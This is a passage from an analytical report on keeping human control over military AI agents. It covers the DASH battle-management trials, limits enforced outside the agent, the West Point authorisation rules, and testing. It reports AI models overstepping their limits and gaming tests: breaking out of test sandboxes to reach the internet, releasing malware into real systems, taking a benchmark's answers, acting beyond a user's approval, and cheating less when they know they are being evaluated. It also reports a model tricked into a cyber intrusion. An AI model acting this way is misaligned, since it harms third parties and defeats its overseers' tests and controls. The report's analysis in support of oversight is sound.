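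| List permitted actions | Battle manager and legal adviser; the agent saves time by drafting | The rule of engagement behind each entry | Whether the agent hides forbidden actions or marks them | The rules, as soon as the commander revises them |
| Match weapons to the target | Agent, but only with help; the battle manager supplies weather and local knowledge | Cloud cover, weapon stocks and the age of both figures | When the agent will propose a heat-seeking weapon | Which weapons are ruled out, and for how long |
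| Build the full plan | Agent, not fully reliable; other units must confirm that their aircraft are free | The tankers, jamming and timing that each option assumes | What happens if one aircraft drops out | One element, while the agent rebuilds the rest |
| Choose and authorise | Commander only; the agent can compare options | The options the agent discarded, with reasons | How the ranking would shift under other priorities | The choice, the priorities and the deadline |
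| Follow the mission and call it off | Battle manager; the agent improves reliability by watching for changes | Everything that has changed since approval | Which changes will trigger an alert | The aircraft's orders, including a recall |

Weapon matching is the most instructive row because the agent depends on a person for the weather. The designers know they must either build a weather feed or give the battle manager an easy way to enter cloud cover. A fixed list would assign weapon matching to the machine because it looks like calculation, and would leave out this dependence.

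The agent also requires information about what people do. If the battle manager moves the tanker by telephone, the agent will keep planning around an aircraft that has left, unless it has a way to detect the move. Lists of what humans and machines do best don't include this requirement. The table's drawback is the number of requirements it produces. Six subtasks have produced 18 for the people's side of the interface alone, and a real air operations centre has many more subtasks.

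### The DASH trials

The largest public set of military experiments on human-machine teams is the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In each two-week sprint, programmers from several companies and one Air Force team build tools in Las Vegas while battle managers try them in simulated combat. The sprints are based on an Air Force model that divides command and control into 52 decisions. The first three sprints each covered one decision, and a later trial called MASH chained those three decisions together.

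The results of the first sprint are from Henley's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (2025), and those of the second are from the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025). The figures for the third sprint are from Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, and those for MASH are from Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*. Henley works in public affairs for the wing that took part, so these are the organisers' own accounts.

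| Trial | Decision tested | Speed | Number of options | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Possible actions against an object | Decisions seven times faster with the tools | Three times as many valid solutions | Machine errors "on par" with human ones |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Best weapon for a target | Under 10 seconds | 30 times as many as people alone | Accuracy similar to people's; one tool about 70% valid |
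| DASH 3, September 2025 | Complete courses of action | Under a minute, against about 19 minutes for people | No figure | 97% usable for the best tool, 48% for people |
| MASH, May 2026 | All three in sequence | Five or six tasks in the time of one, by one captain's account | No figure | No figure |

Most possible flaws in the method could not fully explain the seven-fold gain in speed. In the first sprint, crews worked through one scenario unaided and then a similar one with the tools. They had more practice the second time, and the official account mentions no crew that took the scenarios in the opposite order. Practice might explain part of the gain, but hardly all of it.

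The size of the gain is less certain. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Maj. Gen. Robert Claude of the Space Force said that in the second sprint the software took about eight seconds and people took 16 minutes, a ratio of 120 to one. Col. John Ohlund, who runs the programme, reported a sixteen-fold gain in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025). Gen. Claude counted ten options from the software against three from people, while Ohlund gave the thirty-fold increase. They may have been describing different tools or timing different parts of the job.

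More options are useful only if somebody can sort them. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. If 70 per cent were valid, 90 of every 300 would be unusable. The tools ranked their output, so a battle manager would look at the top few and ignore the rest. The share of those top few that would work is therefore the important number, but the published results don't include it. Claude warned that the options were not always viable, giving the example of a tool that picks an infrared weapon without taking account of cloud.

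### How far the 97 per cent figure goes

The third sprint produced the most striking result of the series, and the one that needs the most qualification. It compares the best of several tools, which produced 97 per cent usable options, with human performance in general, at 48 per cent. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that the operators were working outside their normal training and under deliberate stress, with an hour for problems that spanned several services. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Because the real networks are classified, everyone worked with unclassified stand-in data.

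The software was also new to the scenario, and war does put people under stress with unfamiliar problems. But the company behind the best tool had first standardised all the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form its program could use. The 97 per cent score therefore reflects both the program and a good deal of human preparation, for which there may be no time in war. Organisers also added the weather by hand, as events such as airfield closures, because the simulation could not fully include it. Generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan, and Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

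The Air Force judged which options were "viable and tactically valid", but in its account it does not identify the judges or say whether they knew which options came from a machine. In MASH, the battle managers who used the tools also evaluated them, while the developers sat directly behind the managers. Although this arrangement is useful for improving software, it is poorly suited to evaluating it independently.

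The comparison is also between machines and people, even though the trials are named after teams. To show that teaming works, an experiment has to compare people using the tool with people alone and with the tool alone. If a tool is right 97 per cent of the time, people can improve on it only by catching errors in the other 3 per cent without rejecting too many good options. The experiment with real and synthetic faces shows why nobody can assume that they will. Lt. Ashley Nguyen, who took part in the third sprint, described some of the outputs as "about 80% solutions" that gave her a starting point. Her account is plausible evidence of useful teamwork, but it comes from one officer.

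Errors accumulate when one AI tool works from another's output. If three tools in a row are each right 90 per cent of the time, their errors are independent and nobody corrects them, only 73 per cent of the final plans are sound. If each is right 97 per cent of the time, the figure is 91 per cent. MASH showed that tools from different companies could exchange data through common software, but Ohlund was still analysing the results when he spoke to DefenseScoop for *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026). He said that a battle manager has no authority to order a space or cyber attack and can only prepare the options for a general. The general would then be choosing among options produced by the chain of tools.

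The latest sprint, which Henley's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (Air Combat Command, 2026) dates to July 2026, seems better designed. Its scenarios included rules of engagement that changed during the run and problems with no perfect answer, and developers and operators could compare runs with and without the tools as they went. But the article gives no figures for speed or quality. None of these accounts reports how often operators caught a wrong recommendation, how the plans would have fared against an opponent who adapted, or how many civilians the plans would have put at risk.

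Other trials provide little quantitative evidence. According to the Atlantic Council, planners at the US Marine Corps' School of Advanced Warfighting have used language models in war games to refine courses of action. In earlier tests by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, a fighter pilot switched off his AI assistant before it could help because he was convinced that it would endanger him, The War Zone reports. In the terms of coactive design, he could direct the assistant but could not predict it, so the off switch kept him safe from it without letting him benefit from it.

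### Guidance written in advance

In Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control*, Annett and Giordano propose moving human control earlier. They agree that approving only the final strike is too late, but point out that approving every intermediate step would give up the speed that makes AI attractive. Their approach, synthesized command and control, builds the commander's intent and the rules of engagement into the software beforehand, as constraints and weights that shape everything it does.

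The essay expresses the idea in terms from signal processing. *A*(*f*) stands for an agent's behaviour, sorted by how often each part changes. Slow parts include the commander's intent and standing policy, and fast parts include reactions to a new threat. A weighting function, *W*(*f*), strengthens or weakens each part according to the mission and the acceptable risk, much as an equaliser turns up the bass and turns down the treble. Applying *W*(*f*) to *A*(*f*) gives *S*(*f*), the resulting behaviour. The mathematics is closer to an analogy than to a design. The essay describes no trial and gives no example of a weighting function. Its text also defines *S*(*f*) as the resulting behaviour, while a caption labels it supervisory constraints.

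The proposal has two advantages. A commander who sets priorities the evening before has time to consult her lawyer and argue with her staff, which nobody can do with 28 seconds per target. The proposal also makes the people who configure the system responsible for more than individual decisions, because their choices affect all of the system's decisions.

The main objection is that whoever writes guidance in advance can't foresee the case at hand. Suppose an agent in the targeting cell scores each option as 0.7 times its speed plus 0.3 times the tanker's safety, both on a scale from zero to one. An immediate strike, at 0.9 for speed and 0.4 for safety, scores 0.75. Rerouting the tanker and striking later, at 0.5 and 0.9, scores 0.62. The commander approved these weights at dawn. At noon a medical flight enters the area, and an immediate strike would endanger it. The formula has no term for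 medical flights, so the immediate strike still ranks first. The second DASH sprint had a milder version of this problem, because its tools ranked options by the commander's intent but could still fail to account for a cloud.

Human subordinates fill the gaps in their orders, but Annett and Giordano are wary of software that does the same. Their 2025 essay uses the phrase "insubordination by algorithm" for an AI system that exceeds its commander's intent by doing something nobody programmed or anticipated. This leaves them with a trade-off, because software that improvises may exceed that intent, but software that keeps strictly to its weights will miss the medical flight.

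The software could return control to a person when conditions leave the range its designers planned for, and the 2026 essay does mention "transition conditions". That could work for the medical flight, which appears on radar as an aircraft the formula does not cover. It would not have worked for the families in the warehouse, because nothing in the agent's data marked them as unusual.

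## Bounded autonomy and how limits are enforced

A commander's advance guidance controls an agent only if it is enforced. Bounded autonomy means that an agent can act without being asked, within limits that people set and enforce, usually through other software. Setting a limit on a ship's gun is nearly the same as enforcing it, because the limit is a number in the gun's code, but the two tasks can be quite different for an agent that takes orders in ordinary language.

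### Limited ability and imposed limits

The term "bounded autonomy" is modeled on "bounded rationality", an idea Herbert Simon developed in the 1940s and 1950s. Simon argued that real problems are far too large for human memory and attention, so people build a simplified model of their situation, reason sensibly within it and settle for an option that is good enough.

Schraagen thinks machines face the same kind of limit. He starts from Kaber's strict test of autonomy and relaxes its three conditions. A boundedly autonomous weapon can survive for a short time with a few functions, depends on settings planners chose beforehand, and pursues the mission's goals instead of its own. It acts on a simplified model of the world, as Simon's decision-makers do.

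Schraagen then separates "platform autonomy", what a weapon does by itself after launch, from "mission autonomy", which covers what the weapon should do and under what constraints. Despite its name, mission autonomy is exercised by people, often hundreds of them, who choose targets, design the weapon and test it. Their decisions limit what the platform can do, which he thinks makes human control of an autonomous weapon possible. People can therefore campaign for meaningful human control without demanding a ban on these weapons.

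Eggert, a contributor to the same book, objects that control before activation does not make control afterwards unnecessary. People may program a weapon to attack enemy combatants, but the weapon later selects the individuals, perhaps for reasons that nobody can reconstruct. Schraagen replies that any gap between what planners intended and what the weapon does is a fault in the weapon's constraints, which testing should have revealed. If a weapon starts setting its own goals, commanders should not use it.

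Schraagen's analogy with bounded rationality conflates limits on ability with limits that people impose. Bounded rationality doesn't make a person obedient, and an agent that misreads a radio intercept has reached the limit of its ability but keeps operating. Only imposed limits give people control, so Schraagen's conclusion depends on how reliably those limits constrain the agent.

Limits work well in a close-in gun, which has nothing to interpret. But if a commander tells an agent to avoid anything near a civilian shelter, the language model decides what counts as "near" and as a "shelter", which moves part of the mission decision into the platform.

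The reply about testing is also weaker for agents. Schraagen defines reliability as giving the same output for the same input. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with US, British, Canadian and New Zealand cyber agencies, warns that agents may respond differently to identical prompts, behave differently under evaluation and even bypass their instructions. By Schraagen's own standard, a commander should reject such an agent for any serious task unless something other than the agent enforces its limits.

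An agent can misunderstand the intent of an instruction even in ordinary conditions. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) relays a case in which an AI assistant altered an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not put them back. The user got the booking but had not approved either step.

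### What software outside the agent can enforce

Ordinary code can almost completely enforce limits on area, time, number of actions and access to tools. It can only partly enforce limits on target type, reversibility and the tasking of other agents, because checking these limits requires judging what something means.

A drone's flight computer can enforce a limit on area by rejecting any waypoint outside a boundary defined by coordinates, whatever the agent requests. The check relies on the drone's true position, so an enemy who falsifies satellite navigation signals can defeat it. The computer also can't enforce an instruction such as "stay clear of the market" this way until someone marks the market's boundary on a map.

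A clock is enough to enforce a fixed time limit, provided software checks it at every request, but a limit such as "until the threat has passed" still has to be interpreted. The allied agencies warn that if a system checks an agent's permissions only at start-up, the agent may keep using one that no longer applies. They advise using credentials that expire when the job ends.

A counter can cap an agent's actions per hour or per mission, and a rate limit can interrupt a long-running task. Designers have to choose the right unit to count, since an agent could put twelve targets into one message.

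**Tools and data.** Software can restrict an agent to tools on an approved list and databases for which it has credentials. The agent may still do harm with a permitted tool. In one of the agencies' scenarios, an agent that installs security patches can write anywhere in the file system. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes them. Restricting its write access to the folders that patches change would have prevented this, even if the agent did not recognise the request as malicious.

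Software outside the agent can enforce a limit on target type by comparing the target's label with a list of permitted classes. But if the agent supplied the label, an ambulance dispatch centre that it mislabelled as a "command post" could pass the check. The check is more reliable when it uses a physical measurement, such as a radar's frequency, or a second source that the agent can't alter.

Designers can mark commands such as "fire" and "delete" as irreversible and block them until a person approves. The agencies advise classifying actions in advance by impact, likelihood and reversibility, but context can change an action's classification. Moving a drone is normally easy to undo, but it could have irreversible consequences if that drone was the only one watching a road that a family is about to drive along.

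**Tasking other agents.** A registry can list which agents may give orders to which others, and software can make every delegated permission expire and record who granted it. But when two agents are allowed to communicate, software can't easily determine whether an ordinary request from one to the other is legitimate. This allows what security engineers call a "confused deputy" problem, in which someone with few permissions gets a program with more permissions to act for them. For example, a surveillance agent that isn't allowed to move trucks could ask the resupply agent to move them.

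### The West Point rules

In an article for West Point's Modern War Institute, Burak Oktenli proposes three rules for enforcing a commander's authority while a system is running. He begins with a cyberattack that an AI company disclosed in November 2025. State-linked attackers tricked a model into treating the operation as an authorised defensive exercise. The model then carried out most of an intrusion against roughly 30 organisations, with people making decisions at only a handful of points. Oktenli concludes that a safeguard inside the model is subject to the same mistakes as the model, so anyone who can influence the model's input may be able to bypass its limits.

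He would therefore put the decisive check outside the model, at the point where an action would take effect, and ideally tie it to hardware the agent doesn't control. The mechanism treats the agent as a black box and governs only whether it may act. This suits armed forces, which buy many systems they can't fully inspect.

Before any high-stakes action, the system must also pause for a fixed period and abort if authorisation does not arrive. This is the reverse of level six on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the system acts unless the operator vetoes the action in time.

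The third rule sets the agent's freedom according to how critical the target is. An agent may collect more sensor data or reposition itself without approval, but a loitering munition about to strike near protected civilian infrastructure needs a person's positive authorisation. The system also hands the decision to a person when its inputs appear less trustworthy or the proposed action doesn't match its own assessment. An operator would see only four outcomes: act, hand over, hold or abort.

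Oktenli reports no trial of these rules. The third is harder to put into practice than the other two because a person or system has to determine the criticality. In the overnight example, the agent classed a shelter as an ammunition store, and a check that relied on this label would have enforced the wrong criticality. An independent check would itself have to look up the coordinates in the shelter database and abort if the database did not respond. Each pause also adds work for reviewers, who may already have too little time for each case.

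Outside enforcement can fail too. In July 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described a test in which OpenAI asked several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, to complete a benchmark of hacking ability. The models found a previously unknown flaw in software that OpenAI hosted, used it to help them reach the internet, and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get the benchmark's solution. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally restrict such activity, so the case is poor evidence of how often agents in ordinary use will try to escape. But it does show that the boundary of the test environment, which was outside the models, failed to contain them. An agent that can find new flaws in software can find them in the software that confines it, which is a good reason to use Oktenli's hardware and to keep the checking program small.

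### What the allied cyber agencies advise

CISA (2026), the US civilian cyber agency, announced the joint guidance on 1 May 2026. The US National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, also signed it. The agencies discuss defence as well as civilian infrastructure, and their basic advice is that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks.

An agent that plans strikes fails that test. The following month, the Pentagon launched Agent Network, which prepares targeting options. The launch broke no rule, because the guidance is general advice and does not bind commanders, but one part of the department had just advised against using agents for such sensitive work.

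Many of the specific measures would suit a headquarters. The agencies want designers or operators, never the agent, to decide when a person must approve an action. An agent should not take high-impact actions without approval or change its own permissions, and in uncertain situations it should stop and refer the matter to a person. The agencies also recommend dividing duties among agents. One agent might read intercepted messages while another has permission to send orders, so that a forged message can't directly trigger an order. Agents should be unable to alter their own logs, and deleting a log should require a person's approval. Organisations should extend an agent's freedom in stages and withdraw it after failures.

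The guidance recommends both firm limits, such as blocking forbidden actions in software, and soft ones, such as writing clear "do-not-do" rules and having a second agent check new tasks against policy. If a forged intelligence report deceives the first agent, a second language model that reads it may well accept it too. The agencies therefore advise using several overlapping layers rather than relying on any one. That is sensible, but a buyer could adopt only the written rules and the second agent, claim to follow the guidance, and have no limit that holds when both models make the same mistake.

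The agencies put resilience, reversibility and containing risk ahead of efficiency. They don't consider what happens when stopping an agent is itself dangerous, but a military user has to.

### Permissions for one agent

Suppose a brigade puts an agent aboard an unarmed reconnaissance drone. The agent watches an area, proposes targets and drafts strikes for an artillery battery. The table gives one possible set of limits.

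| Activity | Permitted unasked | Needs approval | Forbidden | If the radio link fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flying and watching | Search a 10 km square until 14:00 | Leave the square or stay later | Cross the border | Search for ten more minutes, then fly home by a preset route |
| Using data | Read three named databases | Read another unit's database | Change or delete logs | Use stored copies and show their age |
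| Proposing targets | Vehicles and radars | Any building | Anything within 500 m of a registered shelter | Store new proposals for later review |
| Planning strikes | Draft six plans an hour and reserve two guided rounds for each | Send a plan to the battery | Fire a weapon | Unsent plans expire, and headquarters cancels the reservations after 20 minutes |
| Tasking others | Ask the weather agent for a forecast | Move a second drone | Create agents or lend out its own permissions | The second drone goes back to its own unit's control |

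The flight computer can enforce nearly all of the first row. Software at headquarters can measure 500 metres from each registered shelter, but it can't account for unregistered ones. Whether something counts as a vehicle depends on how the agent interprets an image, so a separate classifier or a person has to check that interpretation before a plan goes any further.

The last column should not depend on the agent's judgement either. If the agent decided whether the link had failed, it could treat an inconvenient order as interference. A timer in the flight computer could instead register a link failure after 30 seconds without a valid signal from headquarters.

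Oktenli wants systems to default to inaction when something fails, but a drone in flight has to circle, land or return home, and each option has drawbacks. An enemy who knows that drones return home when they lose radio contact can drive them away by jamming the signal, and one who knows that they keep searching can feed them false targets while nobody is monitoring them.

A radio failure is more serious for armed systems. The Department of Defense's 2012 directive, which was replaced in 2023, barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms from selecting and attacking new targets when communications were lost. They could still attack targets that an operator had already selected. That compromise is reasonable when the target is a radar on a hilltop, but riskier when it is a truck that may have driven into a village since the link went down.

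### How permitted steps add up

Checking each action separately can miss harm that comes from a sequence. Oktenli describes operations in which each step, such as moving, scanning or opening something, is permissible and doesn't show where the series leads.

Under the row on planning strikes, the agent may draft a plan and reserve rounds for it. Suppose the battery has twelve guided rounds, and the agent reserves two for a strike on a parked truck. It does the same for five more vehicles, and within an hour it has reserved all twelve. An infantry company then comes under fire and calls for support. Someone at headquarters can cancel a reservation in a few minutes, but the company takes casualties during those minutes. Each reservation was permitted and reversible, but the agent had no permission to tie up all the rounds, and the casualties cannot be reversed.

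A cap on total reservations, say four rounds at a time, would prevent this. It works because rounds are easy to count and someone foresaw the need to count them. An irreversibility budget extends the idea from one resource to the whole mission by keeping a running total of effects that nobody can undo.

Counting helps less when the steps change what people know. At 11:40, the drone leaves a road junction where it has seen nobody and goes to identify some trucks. At noon, traders set up a market at the junction. Ten minutes later, an intercepted message indicates that a missile launcher is there, and the agent drafts a strike with a note that it has observed no civilians. The note is accurate, but the observation is half an hour old. An officer approves the plan and the battery fires. The agent has stayed within its permissions, and the approval step has worked as designed.

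To catch this, the outside check has to examine the finished plan as well as the steps that produced it. For example, it could reject any strike for which the last look at the target is more than five minutes old, which requires only subtracting one time from another. But designers have to foresee each such rule. Oktenli's emphasis on criticality doesn't remove that need, because it sends the strike to a person who may have no reason to ask when the drone last saw the junction.

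### Stopping by default against a faster enemy

A force that stops whenever authorisation is missing will lose some engagements. Its opponent may let its own machines continue without authorisation, shoot first, and jam the radio links that authorisation depends on.

Missile defence is the strongest case for this objection. A ballistic missile or a salvo of anti-ship missiles may leave a crew less than a minute to respond. Holding fire is not a safe state, because the people who die if the system waits are those it exists to protect. The Department of Defense's current directive accounts for this by exempting some autonomous weapons from its special senior review. The exemption covers operator-supervised weapons that defend occupied bases or crewed vehicles against urgent or massed attacks, or that defend deployed drones. In all three cases, the weapons may target only objects.

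Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani (2026) give a similar example from cyber defence in *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence*. A power grid must isolate a compromised substation within milliseconds to stop failures from spreading, but authorisation procedures take minutes. They acknowledge that fully agentic cyber defence is still largely conceptual, but ordinary automation faces the same time pressure.

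A small calculation shows when stopping is the worse default. Let *p* be the probability that a threat is real, *k* the chance that firing stops it, *M* the expected deaths if a real threat gets through, and *F* the expected deaths if the system fires by mistake. If there is no time to learn more, firing costs fewer lives on average when *p* × *k* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*. This gives a threshold of

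*p* > *F* / (*kM* + *F*).

If a missile would kill 50 people at a base, an interceptor works 80 per cent of the time and a mistake would kill a crew of two, the threshold is about 5 per cent. Letting a parked truck go might lead to half a death on average, because the force can probably find it again, while a mistaken strike might kill ten civilians. With the same 80 per cent success rate, the threshold for striking the truck is about 96 per cent. These inputs are invented. The law of armed conflict does not reduce to counting lives, but the formula shows why one default can't suit both jobs.

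It also leaves open how well anyone knows *p*. For the Patriot crews of 2003, firing by default might have been sound against ballistic missiles but unsound against anti-radiation missiles, which is how the radar had classified the Tornado. This distinction would not have saved the F-18, because a false ballistic missile track led to its loss. Schraagen plays down the risk from close-in weapons because they attack objects and not people, but those objects can include crewed aircraft.

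The most convincing reply to the objection is that a commander can authorise fire before an attack. For example, she can authorise a battery to fire until six in the morning at objects that are within a fixed volume of airspace and on a ballistic path towards her base. If a missile arrives at three, the outside check finds a valid authorisation and permits the shot at once. If the authorisation has expired or the object is outside that airspace, the system holds fire. Oktenli does not discuss missile defence, but his rule applies when authority is missing and does not specify how recently it must have been given. Yazdinejad and colleagues take the same approach to the power grid. In their scenario, the system may isolate part of a network or block traffic on its own, but may not operate physical switches or change the logic of the relays that protect equipment.

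Advance authorisation has to be narrow, however, or forces can use it to avoid the rule. It suits missile defence because a few physical measurements describe the threat fairly well and the defender knows what it is protecting. A target category such as "enemy command posts in the city" has neither advantage. Most work by targeting agents is also much less urgent than missile defence. The officer in the overnight example was short of time only because of the brigade's own schedule.

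Oktenli argues more broadly that limits can increase speed, because commanders won't send a system forward if they can't control what it does there. He compares such limits to the safety catches on weapons. The argument is plausible, but he offers no evidence that forces with firmer limits field autonomous systems sooner.

Others doubt that live supervision is always necessary. Wood, a researcher at Hamburg University of Technology, argues that armed forces can permissibly use weapons that select and engage targets without human oversight at the time. Schraagen cites a related argument by the lawyer Rebecca Crootof. If every attack required an operator with a full view of the target area and a way to call it off, whole classes of guided weapons would become unlawful, and forces might use less accurate weapons that kill more civilians. These arguments count against requiring a person's approval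 at the last moment, but not against requiring a valid authorisation with limits of its own.

The objection still has some force in cases that fall between missile defence and planned strikes. Suppose an armed drone finds a mobile launcher that will probably leave within ten minutes, and the enemy is jamming the radio. If the commander has authorised attacks on that type of launcher in that area for the next hour, the drone can strike, and she accepts the risk that it has mistaken a fuel truck for a launcher. Without that authorisation, the launcher escapes and may fire later at her own troops. She has to weigh those two risks before take-off, while her lawyer and intelligence staff can still advise her.

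## Testing agents before use and measuring control during use

A commander who sets an agent's limits before a mission relies on what testers have learned about its behavior. Military testing developed around weapons with fixed designs, and it is much harder to apply to software that reads ordinary language and chooses its own steps. Some researchers therefore want armed forces to measure human control throughout a mission as well as test agents beforehand.

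### Why ordinary weapons tests fit agents poorly

A test team typically fixes a weapon's design, lists the conditions in which troops will use it and repeats trials until it can estimate how often the weapon fails. If *n* independent trials produce no failures, the team can be about 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate is below 3/*n*. If 300 missiles of the same design work in a row, that design probably fails less than 1 per cent of the time, provided that the trials resemble real use and nobody changes the design.

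Trials can cover only a small part of the situations an agent will meet in real use. A close-in gun responds to a few measurements that testers can vary in turn, but the resupply agent reads messages, databases and orders. If only ten features of its situation mattered, and each could take three values, there would be 59,049 combinations to test. Testers might also leave out a feature that causes a failure, such as an out-of-date database entry.

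Agents also change often, as the change of model inside Maven showed. If a full test takes four months and the supplier issues a new model every three, the supplier will have replaced each model before its test is finished. Testing every version would take more staff, but the Pentagon cut staff at its operational testing office in 2025.

Agents that pass tests alone can also fail together, and the number of pairs to consider rises from 45 with ten agents to 4,950 with 100. Suppose an agent puts the chance that a missile launcher is in a village at 50 per cent. An intercepted message triples the odds, which raises the chance to 75 per cent. A second agent repeats the finding in its own summary, and the first treats the summary as new evidence and triples the odds again, which raises the chance to 90 per cent. Testing either agent alone would probably not reveal the mistake, because the summary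 is accurate and the first agent would be right to raise its estimate if the summary came from a separate source.

An agent can pass a test by exploiting a flaw in it, and so appear to have an ability that it lacks. For example, an agent that picks the right weapon for every target in a simulator may have found the file where the simulator stores the correct answers. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that the AI Security Institute, a British government research body, found cheating in all its capability evaluations.

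### Agents that entered real systems during tests

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed in July that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests. In September, Anthropic published a fuller assessment that added a fourth incident. The models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

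Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that their targets were simulated. It later concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured carrying on, and had been willing to cause harm to finish the task. It also admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based only on what they wrote.

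The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5, which released malicious software that 15 real systems installed. Researchers reran the incident from intermediate points and changed the evidence the model saw. Clearer signs that its environment was real had little effect, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. An unreleased research model stopped during its own incident once it concluded that its target was real, but it carried on in most reruns.

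The models were doing hacking exercises without their usual safeguards. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment and no goal beyond the assigned task, and it considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. These findings are less reassuring for a military cyber unit, which may well order an agent to attack. Armed forces also rehearse with the software they use in operations, so an agent might mistake a real operation for another exercise.

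Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed misbehaviour this serious. In a later replication, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 30 per cent for the newer Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5. Because versions can differ this much, a test of one is weak evidence about the next.

In a separate incident during AISI's own tests, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that in simulated replications the model often attacked even when it stated, in response to direct questions, that doing so would harm real people, and that other companies' models produced similar results. They advise evaluators to count harmful behaviour as evidence even when a model describes the situation as a simulation in its reasoning.

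AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute could resume most of its work by October, with tighter internet controls and real-time monitoring. A military test range for agents would need similar precautions, because the test itself can cause harm.

### Agents that behave differently when tested

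A model may also behave better in a test than in use. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) defines "evaluation awareness" as the ability to tell testing from deployment and adapt its behaviour accordingly. AISI published new figures on this in December 2026. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), in 96 per cent of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that an evaluator was reading its reasoning.

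The test results could still be valid despite the 96 per cent figure, because a model that suspected a test everywhere might behave the same way in tests and in real use. Testers need to know how much the suspicion changes what the model does, and there is little evidence on that. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an experiment, done in a couple of days, in which Claude Fable 5.2 was told that its environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The share of runs in which it cheated fell from 34 to 7 per cent. With the same added line, the previous version's share fell only from 57 to 53 per cent.

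This was one artificial environment, and peralice calls the work very tentative. But if the gap were typical, a force whose tests were obvious to the agent would underestimate its cheating almost fivefold. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises Anthropic for not publishing estimates of this kind. The company reported that test awareness had influenced a choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43 per cent of audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three other recent models, but said little about how the choices changed.

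*Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness, the ability to recognize when they are being tested, to nearly the American level within a few months. A force can make tests harder to recognize by using real message traffic and running unannounced trials during routine work, but it can't give a simulated strike real consequences.

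### Wargames with language models

Researchers also use wargames to find out what models would advise in a crisis. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), three models played the leaders of opposing states in a nuclear crisis. Threats provoked escalation more often than compliance. No model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, even under acute pressure, although models sometimes reduced the level of violence. Strategic nuclear attacks were rare but did occur.

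*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) is a broader and more controlled study. The researchers wrote 151 scenarios, varied which country the model advised and, in some versions, added sentences that raised the pressure. They ran the resulting 9,514 prompts five times each on eight American and Chinese models. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for Baidu's ERNIE to 23 per cent for the Chinese model GLM. Most of GLM's nuclear choices were threats.

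Averages can hide a model's extremes. Google's Gemini was the model most likely to choose no escalation (58 per cent) and also the most likely to choose nuclear use (1.9 per cent). Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Jensen and colleagues note that such differences may be strategically appropriate, but their study design can't show whether they are. Models that behaved alike in one area, such as arms control, often differed in another, so a reassuring result on one kind of decision may not apply to others.

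All five runs of the same escalation prompt gave the same answer in only 43 per cent of cases. Even a fairly consistent model could score this low, since one that gave its most common answer 85 per cent of the time would give five identical answers in about 44 per cent of cases. But it would also give at least four matching answers in about 84 per cent of cases, and the tested models did so in 67 per cent. They must therefore have been fairly consistent on some prompts and chosen almost at random on others. The researchers used a setting that allows some randomness and shuffled the answer options each time, which is appropriate when testing for stable preferences.

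Neither experiment shows how an agent would behave in a headquarters. Jensen and colleagues used multiple-choice questions with no correct answers, and newer models have replaced the ones in both studies. A model may also treat an obviously fictional crisis as a game. Chow reports that in one safety test, DeepSeek's V4 Pro wrote that its scenario was probably fictional. Before relying on a planning agent's advice, buyers should ask it the same question many times, varying the wording and the countries.

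### Sahoo's measure of control

Testing agents before use leaves enough uncertainty to justify measuring control during use as well. The most detailed proposal is the Agentic Military AI Governance Framework, from Subramanyam Sahoo's *The Controllability Trap*. Sahoo treats human control as a quantity that can rise and fall during a mission. He identifies six ways of losing it and gives each a metric that runs from 0 (no control) to 1 (full control).

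1. Interpretive divergence occurs when an agent understands an order differently from the person who gave it, perhaps because an enemy has planted false reports. Operators write down what each of *N* test orders means, and evaluators score the distance *d* between that meaning and the agent's interpretation from 0 to 1. The metric is *n*₁ = 1 − (1/*N*) × Σ*d*. An agent that gets nine of ten orders exactly right and misses the tenth by 0.5 scores 0.95.

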